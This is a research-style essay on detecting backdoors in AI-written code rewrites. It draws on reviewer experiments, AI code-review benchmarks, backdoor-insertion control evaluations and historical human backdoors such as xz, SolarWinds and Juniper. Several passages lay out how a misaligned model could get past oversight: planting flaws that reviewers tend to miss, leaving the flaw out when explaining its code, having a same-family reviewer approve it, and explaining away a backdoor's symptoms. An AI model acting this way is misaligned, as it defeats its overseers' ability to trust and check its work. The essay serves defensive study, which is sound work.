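Its guide had presented migrations as ideal work for AI because tests can judge the result objectively. In the November account, however, code for live systems is easier to produce than to check. *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives* (Smith, 2026) draws the same lesson for other companies. Wallach had made a similar point about TRACTOR.

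The Messages API and Bun rewrites also partly match Redwood Research's scenario, in which models rewrite an AI company's infrastructure. Anthropic could compare the new code with the old, and it spent months on one service. If models worked as fast as Redwood imagines, a company would be much more tempted to skip those months.

### Two rewrites by people

Some rewrites failed and others succeeded before AI began writing them, and two recent ones show how much depends on the checks. The first is a Rust rewrite of the GNU coreutils, the basic Linux commands for tasks such as copying, deleting and listing files. Volunteers spent more than a decade on it. They run GNU's own test suite on the Rust versions and use differential fuzzing on some of the commands. Canonical made the Rust versions the default in Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025.

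A regression appeared within weeks. The `date` command accepted an option to show when a file last changed, but ignored it and printed the current time. Nothing crashed, and the date looked plausible. Ubuntu's automatic updater relied on that option, so the omission, though unintentional, stopped some machines from checking for updates and kept security fixes from reaching people.

Canonical then paid the security company Zellic to audit the code before the next long-term release. In April 2026 Canonical disclosed more than 40 vulnerabilities in the Rust coreutils, most of them found in this audit. Many were race conditions, in which an attacker could swap a file after a command checked it and before the command acted on it, redirecting the action to a different file. In others, a command briefly gave files looser permissions than it should have, or ignored errors. Safe Rust prevents none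 of these, because they concern the order of requests to the operating system and not the program's own memory. Canonical kept the GNU versions of the copy, move and delete commands in Ubuntu 26.04 while developers worked on the remaining races.

Ordinary differential testing would also have missed most of the races, because it runs each command alone, and a race changes what a command does only if another program interferes with its files at the right moment. GNU's programmers had learned over decades to guard against many such attacks, but they did not always write tests for these precautions, so a rewrite could omit some of the precautions and still pass the tests.

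Amazon's cloud service provides the most thorough comparison. Its authorization engine decides whether to allow each customer request, about a billion times a second. A mistake could expose customers' data or lock them out. Amazon's engineers spent four years building a replacement for the old Java engine. They wrote it in Dafny, a language designed for verification, proved that it meets a formal specification, and compiled it to readable Java.

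The specification might still have misdescribed the old engine's behavior, so the engineers ran the old and new engines on the same requests throughout the project and compared them on 10¹⁵ samples of production traffic before the switch. Amazon deployed the new engine in 2024 without incident, and it ran three times as fast as the old one.

Perfect agreement on a quadrillion samples would put the failure rate below three in a quadrillion, by the 3/*n* rule for random tests with no failures. At a billion requests a second, that still allows one wrong decision about every four days. The traffic also includes only what customers sent during the comparison, and an attacker might send something no customer ever had. The proof covers those requests, so each method makes up for a weakness in the other. Amazon's replacement took four years of expert work, compared with eleven days for Bun's rewrite,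 but Amazon was replacing the component that decides who may see what.

### What a low count of regressions measures

A regression gets onto a list like Sumner's when someone runs into it and reports it, so the count reflects how often the new program fails in ordinary use. If Fable 5 had put a backdoor into Bun that responds only to an input known to an attacker, users would still have reported the same 19 problems, the test suite would still have passed, and Claude Code would still have started 10% faster. The public record is very weak evidence about whether there is a backdoor, because it would look almost the same either way.

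The checks in these projects also gave the model writing the code opportunities that a suspicious customer would have refused. In the Bun port, the agents could run the whole test suite while they worked, and Claude reviewed code that Claude had written. In Krieger's port, Claude wrote many of the tests. These arrangements were meant to produce good software quickly, and they did. None of the accounts reports any sign of sabotage, which fits AISI's finding that Claude models did not sabotage research tasks unprompted. But this adds little support to that finding, because nobody designed these projects to expose hidden flaws.

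Of these cases, the coreutils come closest to a test that treats the writers as hostile, although they were honest. The coreutils were the default on a widely used system for months, and the best-known complaint was about a date. Then an outside company looked for ways to attack them and found dozens of vulnerabilities.

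## Experiments on whether reviewers notice planted flaws

In ordinary code review, reviewers mostly check whether a change works and whether other programmers will be able to read it, rather than searching for vulnerabilities as Zellic did in its audit of the coreutils. Experiments with planted flaws suggest that many reviewers overlook security holes for this reason.

### What developers find when they review a change

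In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues had 150 people review 160 lines of Java that let users register with a website. Most were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted two flaws. The code wrote unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which experts have long considered broken.

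Of the 33 participants who got no special instructions, one noticed the passwords in the log (3%) and seven noticed MD5 (21%). Another 41 heard that the researchers were interested in security problems, and 19 of them noticed the passwords (46%) and 25 noticed MD5 (61%). Two more groups heard the same and also worked through a security checklist, which for one group contained only questions relevant to this code. Neither group did significantly better than the 41 without a checklist.

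The one uninstructed participant who spotted the passwords worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Others said they had focused on structure and readability, or had assumed someone else would check security. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious change had also received a warning from someone else.

In an earlier experiment, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of a program that manages employees' holidays. Every copy contained one of two security flaws and also an ordinary bug, a special case that the code handled wrongly, which allows a comparison between the two kinds of mistake. Eighty people got SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The other 66 got a less familiar flaw, which let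 users gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Flaw | Found in the first review | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked negative number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 | 45 |
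| Ordinary bug | 76 of 146 (52%) | 0 | 70 |

The warning helped much less with the unfamiliar flaw. Eight people who missed it said they thought the ordinary bug was the vulnerability. A large rewrite with many accidental bugs gives reviewers many chances to make the same mistake.

Both experiments recruited volunteers online, and in each, fewer than a third of the people who opened the study were included in the results. The volunteers had never seen the code before, so maintainers who know their own project might do better. On the other hand, the researchers did not disguise the flaws, and the changes were short. The pull requests in GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime were about forty times as long.

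### The "hypocrite commits"

Experiments on maintainers at work are rarer, and the best known caused a scandal. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers used false identities to send patches (small proposed changes) to Linux kernel developers, according to an official timeline that Machek (2021) quotes on the kernel's mailing list. The patches seemed to fix minor problems but would have introduced memory errors. The researchers called them "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a program's code).

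Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, claim to have shown that a malicious contributor could get vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel. They attribute this to the project's openness to strangers, its overworked maintainers and the complexity of its code. They say they kept their patches in email exchanges and out of the real code so that no users would be harmed.

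The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board organised a review of everything the university had contributed. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the review found none of the deliberately faulty code in the main kernel. Wu and Lu had planned to stop the patches from going in, so the patches' absence doesn't show that a reviewer caught them. Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, objects that the experiment consisted of three submissions and that the paper leaves out their results. Even with the results, three submissions would be too few to estimate a detection rate.

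Wu and Lu's study of past kernel vulnerabilities is more informative. They looked at recorded vulnerabilities for which both the change that introduced the flaw and the change that fixed it are known, and traced 9.8% of them to patches of fewer than 30 lines meant to fix minor problems. The contributors had made honest mistakes, and maintainers had accepted all of the patches. One of the flaws stayed in the kernel for five years.

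The main ethical objection was that the maintainers had not agreed to take part. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), David A. Wheeler, who devised diverse double-compiling, argues that informed consent is a basic rule of research on people in the US. He adds that the IEEE found that the paper had not followed ethical guidelines, and that its authors had withdrawn it. Another commenter thinks it absurd to compare the study with medical experiments, since employers routinely send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. A third replies that someone senior authorises those emails and that employees accept this monitoring when they take the job.

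The affair also took up a lot of the maintainers' time, as 85 developers helped re-examine the university's work. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the stable version of the kernel, banned the whole university in April 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The university apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

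The ban came after a later batch of patches. One commenter on LWN says these were made in good faith but were so poor that nobody could tell them from sabotage. If so, experienced maintainers who already suspected these contributors still couldn't infer their intent from the code.

Asking maintainers for consent would have removed the main objection, but it would also have changed the result. The reviewers Braz and colleagues studied found far more flaws once they knew that somebody cared about security, and maintainers who expect planted flaws would presumably find more too.

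### How much review people still do

Reviewers can only notice flaws in code they read, and people are reading a smaller share of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

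| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is fair evidence that quality had not collapsed. But a company reverses a change only when someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure misses many defects.

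Microsoft kept up closer review when it let an AI agent work on .NET, the platform most of its services run on. Between May 2025 and March 2026, the agent opened 878 pull requests in the main repository, and maintainers merged 535 of them. The merged ones averaged 16.5 comments, compared with 12.4 for those written by people. However, ten reviewers wrote 61% of all comments. About two thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, which also need careful reading because the agent sometimes writes tests that treat an existing bug as the correct result.

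Stephen Toub, who also ported the Copilot runtime, started nine of these pull requests from his phone on a single flight. He estimates that they created five to nine hours of review work for his colleagues. Three of them were still open a week later. Toub writes that "the bottleneck has moved" and thinks the only sustainable remedy is to have AI help with reviewing as well. An AI tool now comments on every pull request in the repository.

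In Redwood Research's scenario, models rewrite the infrastructure they run on, so AI companies' own code matters most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it, although this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%.

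Human review may be even less independent than these figures suggest. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or to guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. If the misaligned model that wrote the code also explains it to the reviewer, it can omit the planted flaw from its explanation.

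### Models as reviewers

Sashiko is an AI tool that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel. Its developers tested it on the bugs behind 1,000 recent fixes, and with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro it found 53.6% of them. From a limited number of manual checks, they estimate the false alarm rate at well under 20%. The sample could only include bugs that human reviewers had missed, since any they caught would never have entered the kernel. This makes it a poor basis for the developers' claim that the tool is in some sense better than people. The result still shows that a model can find many honest mistakes that people have missed.

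BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the company Quesma, measures whether models can find backdoors. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński et al., 2026) describes how the researchers added backdoors by hand to open-source network programs and compiled them. An AI agent gets only the compiled program and reverse-engineering tools, and in most tasks it has to identify the function that contains the backdoor. This is harder than reading source code because compilation removes names and structure. To compensate, the researchers planted backdoors that a skilled person could find fairly easily.

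The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the planted backdoors. Across all models, agents wrongly reported a problem in 28% of their attempts on clean programs. In the later results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49% and raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs.

False alarms are a serious problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 programs contain one. A reviewer with Gemini's detection and false-alarm rates would flag about 17,000 programs, and only 49 of those would have a backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical detector should flag fewer than one clean program in 100,000.

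OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest effort setting, found 46% of the planted flaws without any false alarms. This is much more promising, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and not all of them involve clean programs. Even if all 33 did, a perfect record would only rule out false-alarm rates above about 9%, by the 3/*n* rule. Quesma lists no models from the GPT-6 generation, and current models may do considerably better.

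One failure in Grabowski and colleagues' tests is especially relevant to rewrites. They had added a backdoor to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, that let outsiders run commands on the machine. Opus 4.6 found the right function and noticed that it ran commands, but assumed this was a legitimate feature because dnsmasq runs commands for other purposes. It never checked where these commands came from. Someone reviewing a rewrite could have looked at the original program, which runs no commands at that point.

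False alarms waste less time if the reviewer has to demonstrate each problem. In *rust-in-peace*, a message to the security mailing list oss-security, Sergei G (2026) describes using AI agents to search for vulnerabilities in popular Rust packages and some larger programs. He discarded or downgraded every suspected flaw that the agents could not trigger in the real code. By 6 August, working demonstrations had confirmed 63 findings, and maintainers had resolved 33 of the 71 reports he had sent them. In his experience, most of the noise in AI-assisted security work comes from findings based only on reading code.

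The natural way to demonstrate a flaw in a rewrite is to give an input that makes the new program do something harmful. But requiring such an input can mean dismissing a correct suspicion. For example, nobody without the secret key could have triggered the backdoor in xz to show that it existed. If a reviewer raises an unproved doubt about the code that checks passwords or signatures, a person should probably still look into it.

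### When a model plants the flaw

Grabowski and colleagues planted their backdoors themselves. In a backdoor-insertion evaluation, researchers instead tell a model to complete a programming task and secretly include a backdoor. They measure how often a reviewer, usually another model, can tell the result from honest work. The score depends on the abilities of both the model and the reviewer, and doesn't measure whether the model would plant a backdoor without being told to.

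Developers can use these evaluations to judge a control protocol, which is a way to use a model's work safely without assuming that the model is aligned. The protocol is meant to limit the damage if the model is misaligned.

Lohrbeer (2025), in *Improved Monitoring of Backdoor Insertion During Code Refactoring*, applied this kind of evaluation to rewrites, using 60 samples. The reviewing model gave backdoored code higher suspicion scores on average than honest code, but the two sets of scores overlapped considerably, and its verdicts were wrong more often than right. Lohrbeer also found that 41% of the honestly rewritten samples behaved differently from the original on some input, enough to count as a backdoor under his definition. He concludes that the definition should also require a vulnerability.

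The original program is still a useful reference, but planted flaws become harder to spot as the number of accidental differences in the rewrite grows, which is another reason to require that the rewrite stay close to the original.

### Honest bugs and planted flaws compared

Sashiko found 54% of accidental bugs, and the best models in BinaryAudit found 49% of planted backdoors. These rates don't directly compare how hard the two are to find, because Sashiko was tested on source code with bugs that human reviewers had already missed, while BinaryAudit used compiled programs with backdoors that the researchers had kept simple.

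Braz and colleagues' 2021 experiment allows a fairer comparison, because each person reviewed code that contained both an ordinary bug and a security flaw. Among the 66 whose code had the negative-number flaw, 37 (56%) found the ordinary bug but only 14 (21%) found the security flaw. Among the 80 whose code had the SQL injection flaw, 65% found it and 49% found the ordinary bug. How familiar the flaw was seems to have mattered more than whether it affected security. The researchers planted the ordinary bugs too, so the experiment does not compare honest mistakes with sabotage.

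Detection rates for accidental bugs probably overestimate how often reviewers would catch planted ones, because a saboteur can choose the kind of flaw. If honest programmers made these two security mistakes equally often, reviewers like these would catch about 43% of them. A saboteur would have good reason to choose the mistake that they catch only 21% of the time.

Adding reviewers also helps less when they miss flaws for the same reason. Participants in both experiments often missed flaws because they were not thinking about security, and a third reviewer with the same habit adds little. If three reviewers each had an independent 21% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one would notice it about half the time, but the chance is lower when they share this habit.

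### Whether a model from the same family is independent

Models from the same developer usually share much of their training. Projects often use them to check each other's work anyway, as when copies of Claude reviewed Claude's port of Bun. Such a reviewer can catch careless mistakes, but it is less likely to notice a mistake that comes from a misunderstanding it shares with the model that wrote the code.

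A reviewing model may share the writer's hidden aim and approve a planted flaw that it has noticed. The models in AISI's tests usually did not continue another model's sabotage, but approving flawed code takes less effort than writing it.

People planted the backdoors in BinaryAudit, so the 49% detection rate above is for a reviewer with no connection to whoever planted them. We can't assume that Claude would do as well on a backdoor planted by another copy of Claude.

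Some developers already have code reviewed by a model from a different family than the one that wrote it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about code review, lists a post about a tool in which Claude writes the code and OpenAI's Codex reviews it. Using two families costs little more than using one model twice, and it makes the writer and reviewer less likely to share a hidden aim.

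A project can accept reports of flaws from any reviewer, including a copy of the model that wrote the code, because a working demonstration of a flaw is equally convincing whichever model produces it. Approvals are harder to trust because nobody can check a reviewer's claim that it found nothing. If the reviewer comes from the same model family as the writer, its approval is reasonable evidence that the code has few careless mistakes, but very weak evidence that nobody planted a flaw.

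## How backdoors planted by people were found

The review experiments used flaws that researchers had planted, whereas real attacks are evidence of how checks perform against somebody trying to get past them. No test suite exposed any of the five well-documented cases, which involve the Linux kernel, Juniper's network routers, SolarWinds' monitoring software, the programming language PHP and the compression tool xz.

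| Case | Where the flaw sat | Time unnoticed | What exposed it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | Source code, in a secondary copy | About a day | Automatic comparison with the master copy | Larry McVoy of BitMover |
| Juniper ScreenOS, disclosed 2015 | Cryptographic constants, and a fixed password in the login code | Over three years for the constants, over two and a half for the password | An internal code review | Juniper |
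| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | Build process | Almost ten months | Investigation of a break-in at a customer | FireEye |
| PHP, 2021 | Source code, on the official server | About five hours | Review after the change went in | PHP contributors |
| xz Utils, 2024 | Release archive, with most of the code in supposed test files | About five weeks | Slow logins and errors from a memory checker | Andres Freund |

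### Linux and PHP: caught within a day

In 2003 Linux developers kept the master copy of the kernel's source in a system called BitKeeper. A second copy, in an older system called CVS, served people who did not want to use BitKeeper. On 4 November somebody added two lines to the CVS copy.

BitMover, the company behind BitKeeper, compared the two copies every night using checksums, short numbers computed from a file's contents. In *BK2CVS problem*, McVoy (2003) told kernel developers that this comparison had flagged a file. The new entries also lacked the usual link to a change in the master copy. McVoy had not yet noticed what the new lines did and called the matter "not a big deal". When another developer asked to see them, he posted them to the list. Within half an hour, readers worked out that a program could use them to take full control of the machine.

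Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* argues that an expert reading the lines casually would have mistaken them for harmless error checking. The readers on the list had a big advantage because the comparison had picked out two unexplained lines from a very large program.

Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, replied that the change could not have reached an official release because he did not take code from the CVS copy. Another developer, Theodore Ts'o, thought a company distributing Linux might have used it. Debian's *CVE-2003-1161* records that the change was never released.

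The attacker in the PHP case put the backdoor in the main source code under the names of two trusted developers. It would have let outsiders run commands on websites that used PHP. Like the "hypocrite commits", the first change was disguised as a minor fix. According to WeLiveSecurity (2021), contributors noticed it during a routine review of changes already in the source. One contributor asked what a line did, and another explained it.

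A developer removed the PHP backdoor about five hours after it was added, according to timestamps in PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021). The attacker restored it the same day, and a second developer removed it again. No release contained it. PHP.Watch also notes that the attacker made little attempt to hide the code's purpose, so this was an easy test for reviewers.

Nikita Popov (2021), one of the two developers whose names the attacker used, at first suspected that someone had broken into the server. Popov withdrew that explanation in a later message to PHP's developers. The attacker had logged in with a password, possibly from a leaked user database. The reviewers could reject the change without knowing how the attacker had gained access.

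### Juniper: output that still looked random

ScreenOS ran on Juniper routers that encrypt traffic between networks. In *Important Announcement about ScreenOS*, Worrall (2015) disclosed that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" and said that Juniper had no reports of anyone exploiting it. The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021) reports that the customers potentially exposed included telecommunications companies and US military agencies.

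Juniper declined to give details, so Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the history from dozens of versions of the software. One change added a fixed password that gave administrator access, and another replaced constants in the random number generator. Anyone who knew a secret number related to the new constants could use some of the generator's output to predict what came next and decrypt traffic.

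To everybody else the output looked as random as before. Checkoway and colleagues conclude that no testing or measurement could therefore have discovered the change. That is true of tests that only watch a running router, but differential testing could have exposed it. The generator always produces the same output from the same starting state, so if a tester had started the old and new versions from the same state, their outputs would have differed at once.

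ScreenOS had a self-test that compared the generator's output with a stored answer. Whoever changed the constants also changed the stored answer. This is another reason to keep a rewrite's expected test results where the model can't change them.

The generator had been weak since 2008, four years before the intruder changed the constants. Anyone who knew the secret number behind Juniper's original constants could have decrypted traffic in the same way, and it is not publicly known whether anyone did. A second generator was supposed to prevent this by processing the first one's output, but a programming error kept it from ever running.

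The laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed the error, as did several experienced researchers who knew that the routine probably contained a bug. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers had introduced the error. A rewrite that was proved equivalent to the pre-2012 version would have excluded both later changes but kept this older error.

### SolarWinds: clean source, backdoored product

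Government agencies and companies used SolarWinds' Orion to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the system that compiled Orion. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes malware that replaced a source file during a build and restored the original afterwards, so developers who read the source before or after the build would have seen nothing wrong.

SolarWinds dates the first backdoored builds to 20 February 2020. The attackers removed their code from the company's systems that June, but customers had already installed the backdoored updates. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, report that the backdoored component was digitally signed. A signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, so this one made the backdoored component look legitimate.

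FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the backdoor while investigating a break-in to its own network. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) traces the discovery to a late-November alert that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye checked and found that the employee had not registered it.

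More than 100 people worked on the investigation. The earliest sign of the intruders was on a SolarWinds server, but nothing on it looked wrong. After running out of other leads, FireEye examined the whole product. In an interview with the US broadcaster NPR, republished by GBH (2020), Mandia said that FireEye went through more than 18,000 files, over 4,000 of them executable, and millions of lines of decompiled code. The Record quoted him as saying "There's no magical wand" for finding backdoors in software that everyone buys and trusts.

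SolarWinds had received two customer reports that it now thinks may have been related to the attack. It investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies, but they did not find the cause. The Washington Times (2021) reports that the attackers compromised nine federal agencies and 100 companies.

FireEye first noticed what the attackers did with their access, much as AISI noticed its agents' network traffic before it found their malicious code. A backdoor that nobody has used yet produces no such activity for investigators to notice.

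### xz: half a second too slow

Many programs use liblzma, a library included in XZ Utils. The server for SSH, the standard way to log in to a machine remotely, doesn't need liblzma, but some Linux systems, including Debian, modify the server in a way that loads the library indirectly.

Over several weeks in early 2024, Andres Freund noticed that SSH logins on a pre-release version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, was also reporting problems in liblzma. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a login attempt took 0.3 seconds with the old version of the library and 0.8 seconds with the new one, although the server gave the same refusal both times.

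Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, first suspected Debian's package, then found that the xz project itself was distributing the backdoor. He had not worked out exactly what the backdoor allowed, but thought it probably let outsiders in or let them run commands before logging in. The slowness came from the backdoor searching through memory when the SSH server started.

Most of the backdoor was in the public repository, where developers can see each change, in files disguised as test data. The part that added it to the finished library was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that a project publishes with each version. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that the repository looked normal while the archives produced a compromised program. The first affected archive appeared in late February, and Freund published his report on 29 March.

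Someone with commit access to xz had added the files. When the backdoor caused crashes and Valgrind errors, the next version worked around them, and the same contributor discussed these "fixes" on mailing lists. Freund concluded that either the contributor was directly involved or their computer had been compromised, and he thought the second was less likely.

A project faces the same danger if the model that rewrote its code also investigates the code's failures, because the model can dismiss a symptom of its own backdoor as an ordinary bug. Someone else should investigate odd failures in security-critical code, even if the model offers a convincing explanation.

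Signatures did not help here either. In a reply to Freund's report, Anthony Liguori inferred that the attacker had the project's signing key, and advised against trusting even its older archives. Fortunately, few Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions, and those that had mostly did so in pre-releases.

Two fairly simple checks could have exposed the backdoor earlier. One is comparing the release archive with the repository, file by file. Freund found a line in the archive that was missing from the source. Archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a project would need to recreate those files independently to tell which differences matter. The other is asking what each test file is for. Freund observed that no test in the first affected version used the suspicious files.

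The extra half second at login that exposed the backdoor would be a much weaker clue in a rewrite. The usual definition of equivalence excludes execution time, so even a perfect equivalence check would not detect the delay. People who run the software might still notice it, as Freund did, but he was comparing two versions that should have been about equally fast. Rewrites often change the speed of nearly everything, so one slow login may not seem suspicious after a port to Rust that makes most operations faster.

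### Which checks would have worked

The answers below are judgements based on the published facts, except where a check actually caught the flaw. The second column assumes that testers ran the old and new versions on the same inputs. The third column assumes a complete proof that the new version behaves like the old one, apart from a reviewed list of intended changes.

| Case | Differential testing | Equivalence proof | Reproducible build | Ordinary review |
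|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Unlikely, as the trigger was an odd combination of options | Yes | No, the flaw was in the source | Possibly |
| Juniper's constants | Yes, if both versions start from the same state | Yes, if the starting state counts as an input | No | Unlikely |
| Juniper's password | Unlikely, as a tester would have to type it | Yes | No | Possibly |
| SolarWinds | Unlikely, as the backdoor was inactive at first | Only if it covers the executable | Yes, on an uncompromised machine | No, the source was clean |
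| PHP | Unlikely, as it needed a special request | Yes | No | Yes, and it did |
| xz | Only if testers timed SSH logins | Only if it covers the finished program and its libraries | Yes, if others rebuild from the repository | Unlikely |

An equivalence proof does well in this table partly because it is the most demanding check. Nobody could have proved a whole kernel or network monitor equivalent to its previous version in those years, and doing so still isn't routine. A proof about source code would also have missed the SolarWinds and xz backdoors, which entered the product during the build. Reproducible builds help detect tampering at that stage but don't reveal backdoors in the source code, so a project needs both kinds of protection.

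Comparing the text of two versions takes much less work. It would have shown the changed lines in Linux, PHP and ScreenOS, but somebody would still have had to read and understand them. A reader who doesn't know where a constant came from can learn little from seeing that it changed.

### Backdoors that nobody has found

Any such list includes only backdoors that somebody discovered. It would look the same however many others remained hidden, so we can't use these cases to estimate what fraction of backdoors a check catches. The times in the first table are also a poor guide to how long backdoors usually last, because they leave out those still hidden.

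The backdoors that people find are probably the ones that are easier to detect. PHP's was barely disguised, the one in xz slowed down logins, and SolarWinds' attackers drew attention by breaking into a security company. If the xz backdoor had started up faster, Freund might never have looked for it. SolarWinds worries that similar tampering may be happening undetected at other software companies.

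The failures are firmer evidence than the successes. Certification did not detect that ScreenOS's second generator never ran, and a valid signature did not stop SolarWinds from distributing a backdoor. Either case alone shows that code can pass the check and still have such a flaw. A success, such as the nightly comparison in 2003, shows that a check can work but not how often it would.

### Small changes and complete rewrites

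The attackers in these cases added small amounts of code to existing programs, and some were patient. In October 2019, four months before they inserted the backdoor, the SolarWinds attackers appear to have tested whether they could alter a release. An AI rewrite, by contrast, replaces the whole program, sometimes within days.

The published arguments about how the size of a change affects detection do not concern AI rewrites. Checkoway and colleagues point out that the ScreenOS backdoor needed only a tiny change because the design was already weak. Adding a backdoor to a program without such a weakness generally takes very invasive changes, which are more likely to attract attention. Ts'o argued in the 2003 discussion that a malicious change is easier to slip in among other plausible changes.

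Every line of a rewrite is new, so even an invasive addition does not stand out as a change. Ts'o's concern therefore seems more relevant than the protection Checkoway and colleagues describe. Staying close to the original, as Bun's rewrite did, reduces the problem.

Differential testing, which compares how two versions of a program behave on the same inputs, is easier for a rewrite than for an ordinary new version, which is supposed to behave differently in places because it adds features and fixes bugs. A faithful rewrite should add nothing, so any unexplained difference deserves investigation. But differential testing would probably have missed most of the backdoors in these five cases.

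The Linux change stood out because it had no record of approval, and FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor by following signs of a break-in. A model asked to rewrite a program, however, has permission to change all of it and does not need to break in anywhere. The closest human parallel is the xz contributor, who published two backdoored releases despite the project's normal controls.
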